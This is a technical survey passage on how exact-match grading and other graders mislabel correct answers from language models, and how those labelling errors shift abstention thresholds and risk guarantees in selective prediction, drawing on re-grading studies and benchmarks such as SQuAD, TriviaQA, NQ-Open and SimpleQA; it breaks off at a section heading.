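# Exact-match scoring of open-ended answers and its effect on abstention thresholds

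## Selective prediction and exact-match scoring

Selective prediction lets a machine learning model abstain on some inputs so that the answers it does give are more reliable. For a language model, each answer gets a confidence score, and the system replies "I don't know" when the score falls below a threshold. Developers usually learn the threshold from a calibration set of questions and model answers, with each answer labeled correct or incorrect. Any procedure that produces these labels is a grader. A common grader for question answering is exact match, which takes little compute and counts an answer as correct only if its text equals a reference answer in the dataset. Most answers can be phrased in more than one way, so exact match marks some correct answers as incorrect, and these labeling errors affect the threshold.

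In *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked Alpaca-7B, a small open language model, which actor plays Draco Malfoy. The reference answer was "Thomas Andrew Felton plays Draco Malfoy in the Harry Potter movies." The model replied, "The actor who plays Draco Malfoy is Tom Felton." The reply is correct because both names refer to the same man, but exact match labels it wrong because the texts differ. An abstention rule learned from exact-match labels withheld the reply, while a rule learned from labels based on meaning let it through.

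An abstention rule compares the model's confidence in a reply with a threshold, without using the reference answer to that question. The wrong label on "Tom Felton" therefore did not cause the refusal. The exact-match rule withheld the reply because its confidence score was below the threshold, which had been learned from thousands of exact-match labels.

### Exact match, from spans to free text

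Most implementations clean up the model's answer and the reference answer before comparing them. For example, Hugging Face's copy of the official scoring script for SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, converts both texts to lower case, deletes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and collapses extra spaces. The answer scores 1 if the resulting texts are identical and 0 otherwise. If a question has several reference answers, the script compares the model's answer with each and keeps the best score.

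This normalisation removes little besides typographical differences. *Quasar* (2017), which introduced a set of trivia questions with free-form answers, describes its metrics as "far from perfect" and mentions that human testers lost credit for entering "0" when the reference answer was "zero".

Exact-match scoring is sound for classification. A classifier picks one label from a fixed list and the dataset stores one label from the same list, so, barring errors in the dataset, the two match if and only if the prediction is right. Exact match is nearly as sound when the task is to extract a span of text from a passage. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 Wikipedia articles and required every answer to be a segment of the accompanying passage, which they say makes evaluation easier. Because the system's answer and the reference answer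 are both segments of the same passage, the main possible disagreement is over where the answer begins and ends. To allow for that, they gathered at least two additional answers for every question in the development and test sets.

People who read the passage and highlighted an answer often failed to match the reference answer exactly. On the SQuAD 1.1 test set, human answers scored 82.3% by exact match and 91.2% by F1, which measures word overlap and so gives partial credit for a span that is a word too long. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference answer) and recall (the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the answer).

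*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) took about 95,000 questions and answers from trivia and quiz-league websites and only afterwards searched for documents containing the answers, so its reference answers were less tied to any particular passage. In a sample of 200 answers, 92.85% were titles of Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia and related databases record alternative names for the things they describe, and adding these aliases as further reference answers lets exact-match scoring accept some correct answers it would otherwise reject. TriviaQA has 16 aliases per answer entity on average, according to *Multi-Mention Learning for Reading Comprehension with Neural Cascades* (2017). *What's in a Name?* (2021) added aliases to the reference answers of three datasets and found the largest improvement in measured accuracy on TriviaQA, where most answers are entities. *CHORD* (2026), a paper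 on detecting false statements in model output, keeps the TriviaQA alias lists because a correct answer may not match the main reference answer.

An alias list lets a scorer accept different forms of a name, but it does not help with a correct answer that explains a process or gives a date less precisely than the reference. Under strict equality, it also does not help when the name appears inside a sentence. Even if "Tom Felton" were on the list for the Draco Malfoy question, Alpaca's reply would still be marked wrong because it also contains "The actor who plays Draco Malfoy is".

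Exact match became standard for short factual questions despite these limits. Srivastava and Memon (2024), in *Towards Robust Evaluation*, surveyed the short-answer datasets released between 2013 and 2019 and found that exact match and F1 were the most common metrics. They point to MS Marco as the exception. Human editors wrote its answers in their own words, and its creators used ROUGE-L and BLEU-1, two other measures of word overlap.

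Like the MS Marco editors, a language model that generates its answer freely can produce any string, and many strings are correct for the same question, but the dataset stores only one or a handful of them. Lee, Kim and colleagues call the resulting gap between true and measured correctness "metric misalignment", and they apply the criticism to F1 as well. In their example, Alpaca's correct reply has eight words after normalisation and the reference answer has ten. They share four ("plays", "Draco", "Malfoy", "Felton"), which gives an F1 of 0.44. A false reply naming Rupert Grint in the same sentence would still get 0.33, because it shares the three words that repeat the question.

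### An early threshold tuned by exact match

Exact match was already setting abstention thresholds before language models answered in free text. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, released SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 questions that the accompanying passage does not answer. Crowdworkers wrote them to look like the answerable ones. A system earns a point for abstaining on an unanswerable question, and the models in the paper do so by estimating the probability that no answer exists and abstaining when this exceeds a threshold. (The scale runs opposite to a confidence score, so a low number here means that the model should answer.)

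The official script, which Hugging Face's *SQuAD v2* metric wraps, contains a function that searches for the best abstention threshold. It starts with the score of a system that abstains on everything, which is one point for each unanswerable question. It then goes through the questions in order of rising no-answer probability, updating the total as if the system answered one more question each time. For an answerable question, it adds the score of the model's answer. For an unanswerable question, it subtracts one point if the model gave an answer. The function returns the no-answer probability at which the total was highest.

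The script runs this search twice, once with exact-match scores and once with F1 scores, and reports both thresholds. So one of the two does come from exact match. A correct paraphrase adds nothing to that total, which means that the search gains nothing by letting the system give it. Four invented questions are enough to show the effect:

| No-answer probability | Question and model's answer | Total under exact match | Total under correct labels |
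|---|---|---|---|
| (abstain on all) | | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | Answerable; answer equals the reference answer | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | Unanswerable; model answers anyway | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | Answerable; correct paraphrase | 1 | 2 |
| 0.4 | Answerable; correct paraphrase | 1 | 3 |

Under exact match, the total peaks at 2, and the script sets the threshold at 0.1, so the system answers one of the four questions. With correct labels, the script would set the threshold at 0.4, and the system would answer all four, three of them correctly.

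Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang reported test results using the threshold that maximised F1 on the development set, so exact match did not determine when their published baselines abstained. The effect of exact-match scoring on thresholds was probably also small on SQuAD 2.0, where answers are still spans and each question has several reference answers.

### Coverage and selective risk

The SQuAD threshold maximises a total score. It comes with no promise about how often the system will be wrong when it answers, and for many uses that is the figure that matters. The literature on selective prediction states it with two quantities. Suppose the system gives an answer whenever its confidence score $c$ is at least $\tau$. Coverage is the share of questions it then answers:

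$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = P(c \geq \tau).$$

Selective risk is the share of wrong answers among those it gives:

$$\text{selective risk}(\tau) = P(\text{answer is wrong} \mid c \geq \tau).$$

If a system receives 1,000 questions, answers 400 and gets 40 of those wrong, its coverage is 40% and its selective risk is 10%. Some methods instead control the probability that a question is answered wrongly, which here is 40 in 1,000, or 4%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns against confusing this probability with selective risk. A system can lower it by answering fewer questions, even if its answers are no more accurate.

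Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises selective risk too. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) describes the standard way to show this tradeoff, a plot of risk against coverage over all thresholds. It also reports the largest coverage a system can reach at a given level of risk. Researchers trace the idea of abstention to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition, in which a machine could reject a character it could not read with confidence.

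The confidence score can be almost anything that ranks answers. For an image classifier, it is often the largest output of the final layer. For a language model, common choices are the probability the model assigns to its own answer and the agreement between that answer and others sampled for the same question. The score need not be a true probability. A model that assigns 0.99 confidence to answers that are right 70% of the time can still support a good threshold if its right answers mostly score higher than its wrong ones.

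### A threshold with a guarantee

A threshold chosen from the risk-coverage curve of a small calibration set can look good on that set by luck. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a procedure that accounts for this. The user chooses a target risk $\varepsilon$, the highest selective risk they will accept, and a small failure probability $\delta$. The procedure searches for a threshold whose selective risk on new inputs is at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set. The guarantee assumes that the calibration examples and the new inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution, so it no longer holds if users start asking different kinds of questions.

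Applied to question answering, it works as follows.

1. Sort the calibration answers by confidence score.
2. Pick a candidate threshold $\tau$. Let $n$ be the number of answers that score at least $\tau$, and let $k$ be the number of those that the grader labelled wrong.
3. Compute an upper bound $b$ on the true error rate of answers above $\tau$.
4. If $b$ is below $\varepsilon$, the candidate passes, and the search moves to a lower threshold, which would let more answers through. If it fails, the search moves to a higher one. The aim is the lowest threshold that passes.

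The bound in the third step is the value of $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} b^{j} (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

The left side is the probability of finding $k$ or fewer errors among $n$ answers when the true error rate is $b$. This probability falls as $b$ grows, and the solution is the value of $b$ at which it equals $\delta$. The true error rate could still be above $b$, but only if the calibration set happened to contain unusually few errors. Geifman and El-Yaniv take the formula from earlier work in statistics and note that it is the tightest numerical bound available in this setting. Better-known formulas such as Hoeffding's inequality approximate it and give looser bounds.

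The search halves the range of candidate thresholds at each step. With 1,000 calibration answers, the first candidate accepts the 500 most confident. If 60 of those are wrong, the error rate is 12%, so the candidate fails a 10% target and the next one accepts only the top 250. If 8 of those are wrong, the observed rate is 3.2% and the bound is about 8%, so the candidate passes. The search then tries the top 375, and so on for ten rounds.

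Each round adds another chance for a bound to fail, so the procedure divides $\delta$ by the number of rounds and uses the result in each bound. The probability that any of the ten bounds fails is then at most $\delta$. If no candidate passes, the procedure still returns a threshold and its bound, but the bound is above the target, so the user has no guarantee at the level they asked for.

The bound is strict when $n$ is small. Take $\varepsilon = 0.10$ and $\delta = 0.02$, and consider a single threshold fixed in advance. Suppose that not one accepted answer is wrong. With $k = 0$ the equation shrinks to $(1-b)^n = \delta$, and $b$ falls to 0.10 or below only if

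$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.02}{\ln 0.90} \approx 37.1.$$

So if every accepted calibration answer is correct, the threshold needs at least 38 of them. With 37, the bound is 10.03% and the threshold fails. One error raises the minimum to 56, two raise it to 73 and three to 88. Larger samples allow a higher error rate, and with 1,000 accepted answers the bound allows 80 errors, or 8%, which is much closer to the target. Searching for the threshold also raises the minimum. With a calibration set of 1,000, each of the ten search rounds gets $\delta = 0.002$, so the threshold needs 59 accepted answers instead of 38 when there are no errors.

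The procedure did well on images. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested it with $\delta$ set at 0.001 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, using a network that was right about 93.5% of the time. For a target risk of 1%, the learned rule kept 78.6% of the test images, and the network was wrong on 0.92% of those. Coverage was lower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the network classified about 21% of the images at a target risk of 2%. In both tests, the network and the dataset used the same fixed list of class names, so checking whether the labels matched was the right way to count errors.

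Later methods relax the assumptions but still need a label. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) uses no calibration set and adjusts the threshold after every question, so it can adapt as its users change. It needs only a signal such as a thumbs up or down, not a reference answer. In the paper's question-answering tests with GPT-5.4, a smaller language model gave this signal, and its grades matched those of human annotators on about 92% of roughly 4,300 answers.

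Sorting is the only step in the 2017 procedure that uses confidence scores alone. The procedure then counts labels to get $k$, computes the bound $b$ from $n$ and $k$, and compares $b$ with $\varepsilon$ to choose the threshold. The proof works for any rule that labels each answer right or wrong, and an "error" in the guarantee is any answer the rule labels wrong. With exact match as the rule, a threshold that passes comes with a valid guarantee, at confidence $1-\delta$, that at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the answers given will differ in wording from their reference answers. The share that is actually false may be far lower, but the calculation would not show this.

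## How often exact match and other graders disagree with people

The gap between an exact-match error rate and the share of false answers depends on how many correct answers exact match rejects. Researchers measure this by having people regrade the same answers. The miss rate, $m$, is the share of correct answers that a grader such as exact match marks as wrong. The false acceptance rate, $a$, is the share of wrong answers that it marks as correct.

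Exact match seldom accepts a wrong answer, because the answer would have to equal a reference that is itself wrong. If it accepts none, its miss rate follows from two accuracy figures, $E$ under exact match and $H$ under human grading:

$$m = \frac{H - E}{H}.$$

If a model scores 45% by exact match and 60% by human grading, exact match has a miss rate of 25%, meaning it marks a quarter of the model's correct answers as wrong.

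### Re-grading studies from 2020 to 2023

The organisers of EfficientQA, a question-answering competition at NeurIPS 2020, had people judge the systems' answers and credited correct ones that were missing from the reference lists. Human judgment raised the systems' scores by 23% on average, according to *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023). If that is a relative increase, exact match had been rejecting about 19% of the correct answers.

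Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, collected 23,260 ratings of answers to SQuAD questions. Raters saw the question, the passage, a reference answer and a model's answer that did not match it. In 55% of these pairs, they judged that the model's answer conveyed at least the same information as the reference and added nothing misleading or superfluous. Exact match's miss rate is much lower than 55%, because most of the models' correct answers matched a reference and were therefore not rated. On the SQuAD development set, exact match missed 14% of the correct answers from BiDAF, an older model, and 7% to 8% of those from Luke and XLNet, which then held the top two places on the leaderboard. SQuAD is a favourable case for exact match because its answers are spans and each question has about three references.

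Exact match misses more correct answers when models write the answers themselves. Kamalloo and colleagues sampled 301 questions from NQ-Open, a benchmark drawn from real Google searches, and collected 1,490 distinct answers from 12 systems. Two annotators with access to a search engine judged each answer without knowing which system had produced it, and a third settled disagreements. Ten of the systems retrieve Wikipedia passages before answering, and exact match missed between 22% and 31% of their correct answers. The other two were the language model InstructGPT with different prompts. Exact match missed 82% of its correct answers when the prompt contained only the question, and 55% when the prompt also included 64 sample questions with short answers. The annotators found the two versions almost equally accurate, at 71.4% and 75.8%, but the exact-match score was nearly three times as high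 with the sample questions.

In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) graded five systems' answers to 3,020 questions from Natural Questions, the dataset behind NQ-Open, and 1,938 from TriviaQA. They considered exact match unusable for four of the systems, all language models, because their answers were too long. They applied it only to the fifth, DPR + FiD, which retrieves passages and writes a short answer from them.

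| Study and dataset | System | Exact match | Human grading | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulian and colleagues, SQuAD | BiDAF | 71.6% | 83.3% | 14% |
| | XLNet | 88.6% | 96.7% | 8% |
| | Luke | 89.8% | 96.8% | 7% |
| Kamalloo and colleagues, NQ-Open | DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% | 22% |
| | FiD | 47.8% | 64.8% | 26% |
| | FiD-KD | 50.8% | 73.1% | 31% |
| | InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9% | 75.8% | 55% |
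| | InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6% | 71.4% | 82% |
| Wang and colleagues, Natural Questions | DPR + FiD | 59.2% | 68.9% | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues, TriviaQA | DPR + FiD | 73.5% | 81.5% | 10% |

Two of these studies test FiD on nearly the same questions but report miss rates of 26% and 15%. They use versions of FiD that differ in size, but the instructions to the annotators probably matter more. Kamalloo and colleagues showed their annotators no reference answers, so an answer could pass even when the reference was wrong. Wang and colleagues told theirs to judge against the reference even when it contained factual errors, and to fail any answer with a spelling mistake. They also dropped questions whose answers change over time. Their 15% therefore comes mostly from differences in wording, while the 26% from Kamalloo and colleagues also includes faults in the dataset.

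### Exact match on recent models

The largest recent measurement is in *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Volunteers from 62 communities wrote 6,191 riddles in their own languages, each with a short reference answer, usually of one to four words. In one German riddle, the solver must name the "German 9/11". The answer is *Schicksalstag* ("day of fate"), a name for 9 November. The researchers tested 28 model configurations on the riddles, and native speakers graded 68,067 distinct answers that simple rules could not settle.

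Across the communities with human grades, exact match missed about 47% of the responses that ultimately counted as correct. For all configurations but one, review raised accuracy by 64% to 166% relative to exact match, which means exact match missed 39% to 62% of their correct responses. For the exception, a very small model, it missed 68%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy after review, at 79.4%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 76.3%. Since the smallest gain was 64%, exact match would have scored Gemini at no more than about 48%.

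These rates should not be applied to ordinary factual questions, because riddles invite unusual answers and the matching rule ignored only differences in capitalization. Still, the result shows that the problem persists with better models. Even a model that can answer a riddle correctly may be unable to predict which of several correct wordings the dataset contains. The losses also varied by model. Weaker models generally gained more from review, and Claude Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning rose from fifth place to third.

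### Why correct answers fail to match

Kamalloo and colleagues found 493 answers in their sample that people accepted but exact match rejected, and sorted them by cause. The table gives the main causes with examples. Its last column is an inference from how exact match works.

| Cause | Two answers that do not match | Share of failures | Would more references help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another form of a name | "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar" | 9.3% | Yes |
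| Paraphrase | "a virtual reality simulator" and "a virtual reality world" | no separate figure | Partly |
| A sentence around the answer | "1995" and "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" | 10.1% | No |
| Different level of detail | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" | 15.0% | Mostly |
| Another valid answer to a list-style question | Any of several government monopolies in the United States | 20.6% | Only if the list is short |
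| Ambiguous question or wrong reference | Two dates for "the next episode" of a series | 14% for both together | Rarely |

The first three causes belong to a larger group, answers with the same meaning in different words, which makes up 50.3% of all failures.

More references help when the correct answers form a short list, such as a person's names or the common formats for a date. Bulian and colleagues measured the effect on SQuAD using word-overlap F1. Luke scored 87.3 with one reference per question and 95.0 with all available references, and the other two models gained about as much. Even with all the references, exact match missed 7% to 14% of the correct answers.

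No list of accepted answers can include every sentence that contains "1995", so it is better to extract the short answer before comparing it, or to prompt the model for a short answer, as the 64 examples did for InstructGPT. Open-ended questions pose a similar problem. For a question about government monopolies, for example, someone would have to list every one in advance.

Faults in the question or the reference are worse, because adding a reference can make exact match accept wrong answers. If "the next episode" has two possible dates, storing both means accepting an answer to a reading the user did not intend. In another of Kamalloo and colleagues' examples, the dataset names "K'iche" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, and the correct answer is "Mestizos". Exact match would accept the correct answer if "Mestizos" were added, but it would also keep accepting "K'iche" until someone deleted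 it. Outdated answers need to be deleted too. Wang and colleagues discarded 590 of 3,610 Natural Questions items (16%) because the answer changes with time or the reference was badly wrong, compared with only 62 of 2,000 TriviaQA items (3%).

Nguyen and colleagues also labelled why exact match missed answers that people accepted. They put 38% of these answers in the category "different valid answers", but that category is loose. It includes *Schicksalstag der Deutschen* ("the Germans' day of fate"), which many people would call a paraphrase. Two native speakers who labelled the same answers agreed well on whether an answer was correct, but much less well on its category.

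### Substitutes that compare strings

Alias lists address only the failures in the first row of the table, about 9% of the total on NQ-Open. They help more on TriviaQA, where string matching missed 9% to 10% of the correct answers from each of Wang and colleagues' five systems, compared with 15% to 24% on Natural Questions. Kamalloo and colleagues point out that alias databases seldom list numbers or common phrases.

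A regular expression, a pattern that matches many strings at once, can cover more variation than a list of answers. Kamalloo and colleagues re-graded seven systems on CuratedTREC, a set of 444 questions whose reference answers are regular expressions. Human grading raised accuracy by 9.9 percentage points on average over pattern matching, compared with 24 points over exact match on NQ-Open. The question sets differ, so the patterns may not explain the whole gap between these figures, and someone has to write them by hand.

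Word-overlap F1 gives a score between 0 and 1, so labelling an answer right or wrong requires a cut-off. Bulian and colleagues tested it on answer pairs that had failed exact match. It agreed with people on 76% of the pairs with a cut-off of 0.5, and on 83% with a cut-off tuned on training data. F1 can be too strict or too lenient. It gives "Napoleon" no credit against the reference "Napoleon's", but gives the wrong answer "P is not equal to NP" a score of 0.84 against the reference "NP is not equal to co-NP". Long answers also score lower because each extra word reduces precision. In Kamalloo and colleagues' sample, InstructGPT prompted without examples averaged an F1 of 27.5 out of 100, although people accepted 71.4% of its answers.

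Wang and colleagues scored the longer answers of language models with a looser string-matching rule, which accepts an answer if it contains any of the reference answers. This rule handles the sentence about Michael Jordan, but it still fails when the answer gives the date as "September 8, 2010" and the reference is "8 September 2010". It also accepts an answer that mentions the reference only to deny it.

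Wang and colleagues published the full counts of right and wrong decisions for this rule and two other graders, BERTScore and a GPT-3.5 judge, so both error rates can be computed on the same answers. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words in two texts. The GPT-3.5 judge is a language model that takes the question, the references and the answer as input and outputs yes or no. The rates below pool all five systems on Natural Questions.

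| Grader | Miss rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a reference (exact match for DPR + FiD) | 20% | 4% |
| BERTScore with a cut-off of 0.5 | 20% | 52% |
| GPT-3.5 judge | 20% | 12% |

All three graders reject a fifth of the correct answers, so miss rates alone don't distinguish them. But BERTScore accepts half of the wrong answers, while string matching accepts hardly any. For comparison, Wang and colleagues had a second person grade a sample of answers from each system, and that person rejected 2% to 5% of the answers the first human grader had accepted.

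### Trained models and early language-model judges

BEM (BERT matching) is a small language model that Bulian and colleagues trained on their human ratings. Given a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, it predicts whether a person would accept the candidate in place of the reference. Its predictions matched human judgments for 90% of pairs that had failed exact match, and for 87% of 300 such answers from a simple system on NQ-Open.

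BEM was trained on answers copied from passages, and its designers warn that it tends to accept generated answers with added details that may be false. Kamalloo and colleagues observed this with both BEM and language-model judges. Of the 493 correct answers that exact match rejected, BEM also rejected 217, a judge built on InstructGPT rejected 149, and one built on GPT-4 rejected 137. The remaining mistakes were concentrated in list-style questions and questions with faulty reference answers, where the reference gives a grader that relies on it little useful information.

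The same graders were much less reliable on the long answers that InstructGPT gave without examples. People rejected 86 of these answers, many of them fluent paragraphs with invented supporting detail. BEM wrongly accepted at least 18 of the 86 (21%), the InstructGPT judge at least 30 (35%) and the GPT-4 judge at least 9 (10%). Because of these false acceptances, the InstructGPT judge scored this version of the model at 77.1%, above the 71.4% that people gave it, even though the judge also rejected some correct answers.

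Longer answers can also raise the miss rate. In Wang and colleagues' data, the GPT-3.5 judge missed 6% of the correct answers from DPR + FiD, which are a few words long. It missed 17% to 20% of those from three language models that answer in sentences, and 35% of those from Bing Chat, whose answers had background information and unusual formatting. The judge's false acceptance rate also rose, from about 8% on DPR + FiD to between 12% and 15% on the other systems.

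Prompting the judge to reason step by step before giving its verdict raised its accuracy on Bing Chat's answers from 69.5% to 80.4% but lowered it on DPR + FiD's answers from 93.6% to 90.2%. Some of the judge's errors had no obvious explanation. For example, it accepted Bidhan Chandra Roy as the first chief minister of West Bengal, although the reference answer was Prafulla Chandra Ghosh.

Entailment models, which predict whether one text must be true if another is, can also be used to compare meanings. To grade an answer, a program can combine the question with the answer being graded to form one statement and with the reference answer to form another, then test whether the first entails the second. "The star was added on July 4, 1960" entails "the star was added in 1960", but the reverse does not hold, so this test accepts an answer more detailed than the reference and rejects a vaguer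 one. It also accepts invented details, because a statement with a false addition still entails the true part. Requiring entailment in both directions rejects those additions but also rejects harmless ones. The three re-grading studies did not test an entailment model on their answers, so they give no error rates for this method.

### Language-model judges in 2026

Judges built on newer models agree with people more often. Most papers report the percentage of answers on which the judge and the person agree, along with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and runs from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect).

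*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compares a GPT-5.6-Sol judge with three human annotators on factual answers from four frontier models. Agreement was 90% to 93% (kappa 0.82 to 0.88), and the judge scored the models 1.4 percentage points higher than the annotators did. In *ListQA* (2026), where each question asks for a list, people graded 3,313 items from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and a Qwen model. The judge, a smaller open model, agreed with them on 92.8% of the items and was slightly stricter than they were. It also agreed with them more often than a cut-off on ROUGE, a word-overlap measure, did.

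Other material is harder to grade. For *BLUEX v2* (2026), two reviewers and a language-model judge graded answers to open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. The reviewers agreed with each other on 94.5% of the grading criteria, and the judge agreed with them on 87% to 89.5%. When the judge was wrong, it had usually accepted something that people had rejected. Agreement was lower, at 80.3% across six languages with a kappa of 0.60, in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026).

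That multilingual paper also contains a rare case of exact matching that is too lenient. On multiple-choice questions, checking whether the model chose the correct option agreed with the reviewers' verdict on the option 98.1% of the time, but with their verdict on the whole response only 85.6% of the time, mainly because some models chose the right option and then justified it with false statements.

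A percentage of agreement cannot be split into a miss rate and a false acceptance rate without further information. If a share $p$ of the answers is truly correct, then

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - \big[\,p\,m + (1-p)\,a\,\big].$$

Suppose that 80% of a model's answers are correct and a judge agrees with people on 92% of all the answers. The judge may be rejecting 10% of the correct answers and accepting no wrong ones, or rejecting no correct answers and accepting 40% of the wrong ones. These two kinds of error would move an abstention threshold in opposite directions.

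Nguyen and colleagues used two judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each agreed with native speakers about as well as native speakers agreed with each other, with a kappa near 0.80 in both cases. Each judge rejected about 5% of the answers that people had marked simply as correct, but 25% to 29% of those that people had marked as valid alternatives to the reference. Assuming that a judge accepts every exact match, these rates and the number of answers of each kind imply that it would reject roughly 6% of all correct responses, compared with the 47% that exact match missed.

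Both judges accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. The judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, which limited the benefit of using two. Agreement also varied by language, with a kappa of 0.65 for Swahili and 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan.

### Graders in benchmarks that allow abstention

Benchmarks that let a model decline to answer need a grader with at least three labels: correct, incorrect and not attempted. OpenAI introduced this scheme in SimpleQA, a 2024 set of 4,326 short factual questions. Its question writers aimed for questions with a single indisputable answer, which removes several causes of mismatch. A prompted ChatGPT model compares each response with the reference answer.

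OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a check of the dataset that gives some idea of the grader's quality. A third person answered a sample of the questions, and these answers matched the agreed ones 94.4% of the time. OpenAI attributed half of the mismatches, 2.8% of the sample, to the grader wrongly rejecting an answer or to the third person making a mistake, and the other half to ambiguous questions and conflicting websites. The grader therefore wrongly rejected at most 2.8% of these answers, but a person wrote them, and models' longer responses are harder to grade.

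To find where that grader fails, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025, *SimpleQA Verified*) collected responses from several models, ran the grader ten times on each response with a setting that makes its output more random, and read the responses whose grades varied most. In some, the model gave the correct answer and then added information or corrected the question. In others, it gave a nearly correct number, said it could not find the information, or hedged without settling on an answer.

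The revised prompt tells the grader to ignore anything beyond the direct answer. It treats a response that lists several candidates without choosing one as not attempted, so a model gains nothing by listing guesses. For numbers, the reference answer now includes an accepted range. For example, the reference for how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 is 8,282, and any figure from 8,199 to 8,365 is correct. The ranges alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score, which here combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones, from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. Whether the change removed errors or added them depends on what a user would accept. For example, a question about the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle now has an accepted range more than 200,000 wide.

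Haas and colleagues also corrected the references. They removed 145 of the 1,218 questions left at that stage (12%) because sources conflicted or were ambiguous, even though the original authors had looked for indisputable answers. The final benchmark has 1,000 questions and uses GPT-4.1 as its grader. Haas and colleagues do not report how often this grader agrees with people.

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, adds a fourth label for partially correct answers. As described by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, it has 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score is

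$$100 \cdot \frac{\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}}{\text{all questions}},$$

so abstentions and partial answers count as zero. A grading error is therefore expensive. When the grader marks a correct answer as incorrect, the model loses two points instead of one, the point it should have gained and another as a penalty.

Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human grading better than three other models did, but they do not say how often it agreed. The grader's instructions are not fully consistent. Under them, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference is "100 million", but "28.1 million" gets only partial credit when the reference is "28", because it is too detailed. An example meant to show that the unit can be left out also accepts a height of 1.75 metres when the reference is 1.73. The corresponding example in SimpleQA Verified has an explicit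 range of 1.72 to 1.74.

It can also be unclear whether a response is a wrong answer or an abstention. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a person and a GPT-4o-mini judge disagreed about whether the model had abstained on 16% of the responses checked. In 10 of the 16 cases, the judge labeled the response an abstention and the person did not. Such errors change coverage as well as selective risk, because a response labeled an abstention is not counted among the answers given.

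The instructions given to the answering model also affect the results. AA-Omniscience tells models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, while the prompt in Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* evaluation tells them that wrong answers carry no penalty and asks for their best guess. Results from the second prompt measure knowledge but provide little information about abstention.

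### Disagreement among annotators and selected samples

Every rate in this section treats human grades as correct, but human graders sometimes disagree. Kamalloo and colleagues' two annotators differed on 202 of 1,490 answers (13.6%), mostly on questions that were ambiguous, asked for a list or depended on the date. In Wang and colleagues' study, whose annotators could see the reference answers, agreement (kappa) was between 0.86 and 0.92 on Natural Questions and at least 0.97 on TriviaQA. In both studies, the researchers were the annotators.

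Human mistakes distort a grader's measured false acceptance rate most when the answering model is good. Suppose a model gives 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, and people reject all the wrong ones but also 2% of the correct ones. They then reject 118 answers, 18 of which are correct. A perfect grader would accept those 18 and appear to have a false acceptance rate of 15%. This effect may explain some of the leniency that Nguyen and colleagues found toward the strongest models.

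Disagreement between the two judges helped identify doubtful cases. Two native speakers disagreed about whether an answer was correct 27% of the time when the judges disagreed, compared with about 3% when the judges agreed.

How researchers choose answers to re-grade matters as much as who grades them. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), a human grader agreed with the automated one on 92.9% of a random sample, but on 86.6% of the full set, which also included answers picked because they could affect the paper's conclusions. The two human graders also agreed with each other less on the full set (85.8%) than on the random sample (92.7%). Selected cases are useful for finding out how a grader fails, which is how Haas and colleagues used them. To estimate $m$ and $a$ for a calibration set, however, people need to grade a random sample of that set,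 large enough to include a fair number of wrong answers, which may be rare.

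## What rejected correct answers do to a learned threshold

The miss rate and the false acceptance rate together fix the gap between the error rate a developer measures and the true one. Take all the calibration answers at or above a threshold $\tau$, and let $r$ be the share of them that are wrong, which is the selective risk. Let $m$ and $a$ be the grader's miss rate and false acceptance rate on these same answers. The grader marks an answer wrong in two situations. Either the answer is wrong and the grader notices, which covers a share $r(1-a)$ of the answers above the threshold, or the answer is correct and the grader rejects it anyway, which covers a share $(1-r)m$. The measured risk is therefore

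$$\tilde r = r(1-a) + (1-r)m.$$

Lee and colleagues prove the same identity in rearranged form. The true risk equals the measured risk $\tilde r$, plus the share of answers that are wrong but pass the grader, minus the share that are correct but fail. A threshold-learning algorithm can compare only $\tilde r$ with the target.

### The tightened target

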